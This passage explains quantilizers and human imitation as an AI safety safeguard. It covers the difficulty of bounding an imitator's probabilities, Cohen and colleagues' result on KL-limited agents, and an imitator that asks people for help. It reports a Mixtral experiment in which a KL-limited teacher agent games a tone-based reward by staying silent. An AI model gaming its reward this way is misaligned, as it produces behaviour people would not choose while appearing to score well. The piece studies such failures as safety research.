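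A remedy should bring the imitator closer to people. Greater variety alone is weak evidence of this, as the results with eccentric prompts and assigned topics showed. Training on human choices looks more promising because it brought two models' answers in games and surveys much closer to people's. Some remedies may therefore not weaken the guarantee, though nobody has shown that one preserves it for open-ended plans.

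K would be difficult to check because it depends on the unknown human probabilities. Chen and colleagues note that their coverage measure generally can't be calculated from data for the same reason. Suppose an imitator proposes a type of plan 1% of the time and none of 1,000 people proposes it. The human probability could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would make K at least about 3. The human probability could also be zero, and then no value of K would be large enough.

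### Plans that people would never choose

Training a model to predict people penalizes it much more for missing what they do than for giving a small probability to what they never do. If an imitator gives a probability of 0.1% to a plan people would never choose, its predictions are only about 0.1% less accurate on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could still choose that plan 10% of the time.

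In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that this problem is worst for simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A careful imitator has no basis for ruling out an action in a situation it has never seen. If it also favours simple explanations, as good predictors tend to, it will give simple actions a meaningful probability. An agent optimising a score can then seek out those actions. For an idealised imitator, they prove that an agent can get close to the maximum score while staying fairly close to the imitator's behaviour, even if the people being imitated would never act that way. Adding training data would reduce the problem extremely slowly.

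The researchers tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a pretrained model. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher and was rewarded when a student, also played by Mixtral, replied in a positive tone. They limited the agent's KL divergence from the original model, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probabilities and the model's. With a limit of 20 for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scorer gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5 out of 1.

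With a limit of 10, the agent shifted partway towards the same behaviour. That limit is roughly enough to make a one-in-22,000 conversation certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly ignored a student saying "I didn't want to bother you." In comparisons by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the original model's transcripts were rated better than those of the agent with a limit of 10 in 85% of cases.

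The experiment is good evidence that a system can stay close to an imitator and still behave in ways that people hardly ever would. It is less informative about a moderate quantilizer, whose KL divergence from its base distribution can't exceed ln(1/q). At q = 0.01 that limit is 4.6, less than half the smaller limit in the experiment. The mathematical result also concerns an ideal form of prediction that no real system can carry out.

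Giving too much probability to a simple plan that nobody would propose is a different problem from narrowness, but one model can have both. The same model might almost never suggest an unusual plan that one person in a hundred would propose. Making its output more varied could add plans of either kind.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) addresses both problems with an imitator that can ask the person it is copying for help. The imitator keeps several plausible models of that person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the person to choose. If one of the models is accurate, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so K is 1. A quantilizer could then keep its original bound of 1/q, provided that it also asked for help instead of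 assigning the remaining probability to actions itself.

In a toy example, the imitator helped a travel agent choose restaurants for three demanding clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, it requested help about 490 times per run, on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. Each recommendation consisted of only four yes-or-no choices, which made the setting easy in that respect.

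Unusual plans would probably cause the most disagreement between the models, so the imitator would often be unlikely to suggest them itself. They would still be available, because the person could propose them when asked. The main drawback is that answering requests takes the person's time. Requests become less frequent as the imitator learns, but an agent that kept facing new kinds of planning problems might need help often. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build this kind of imitator from a large language model.
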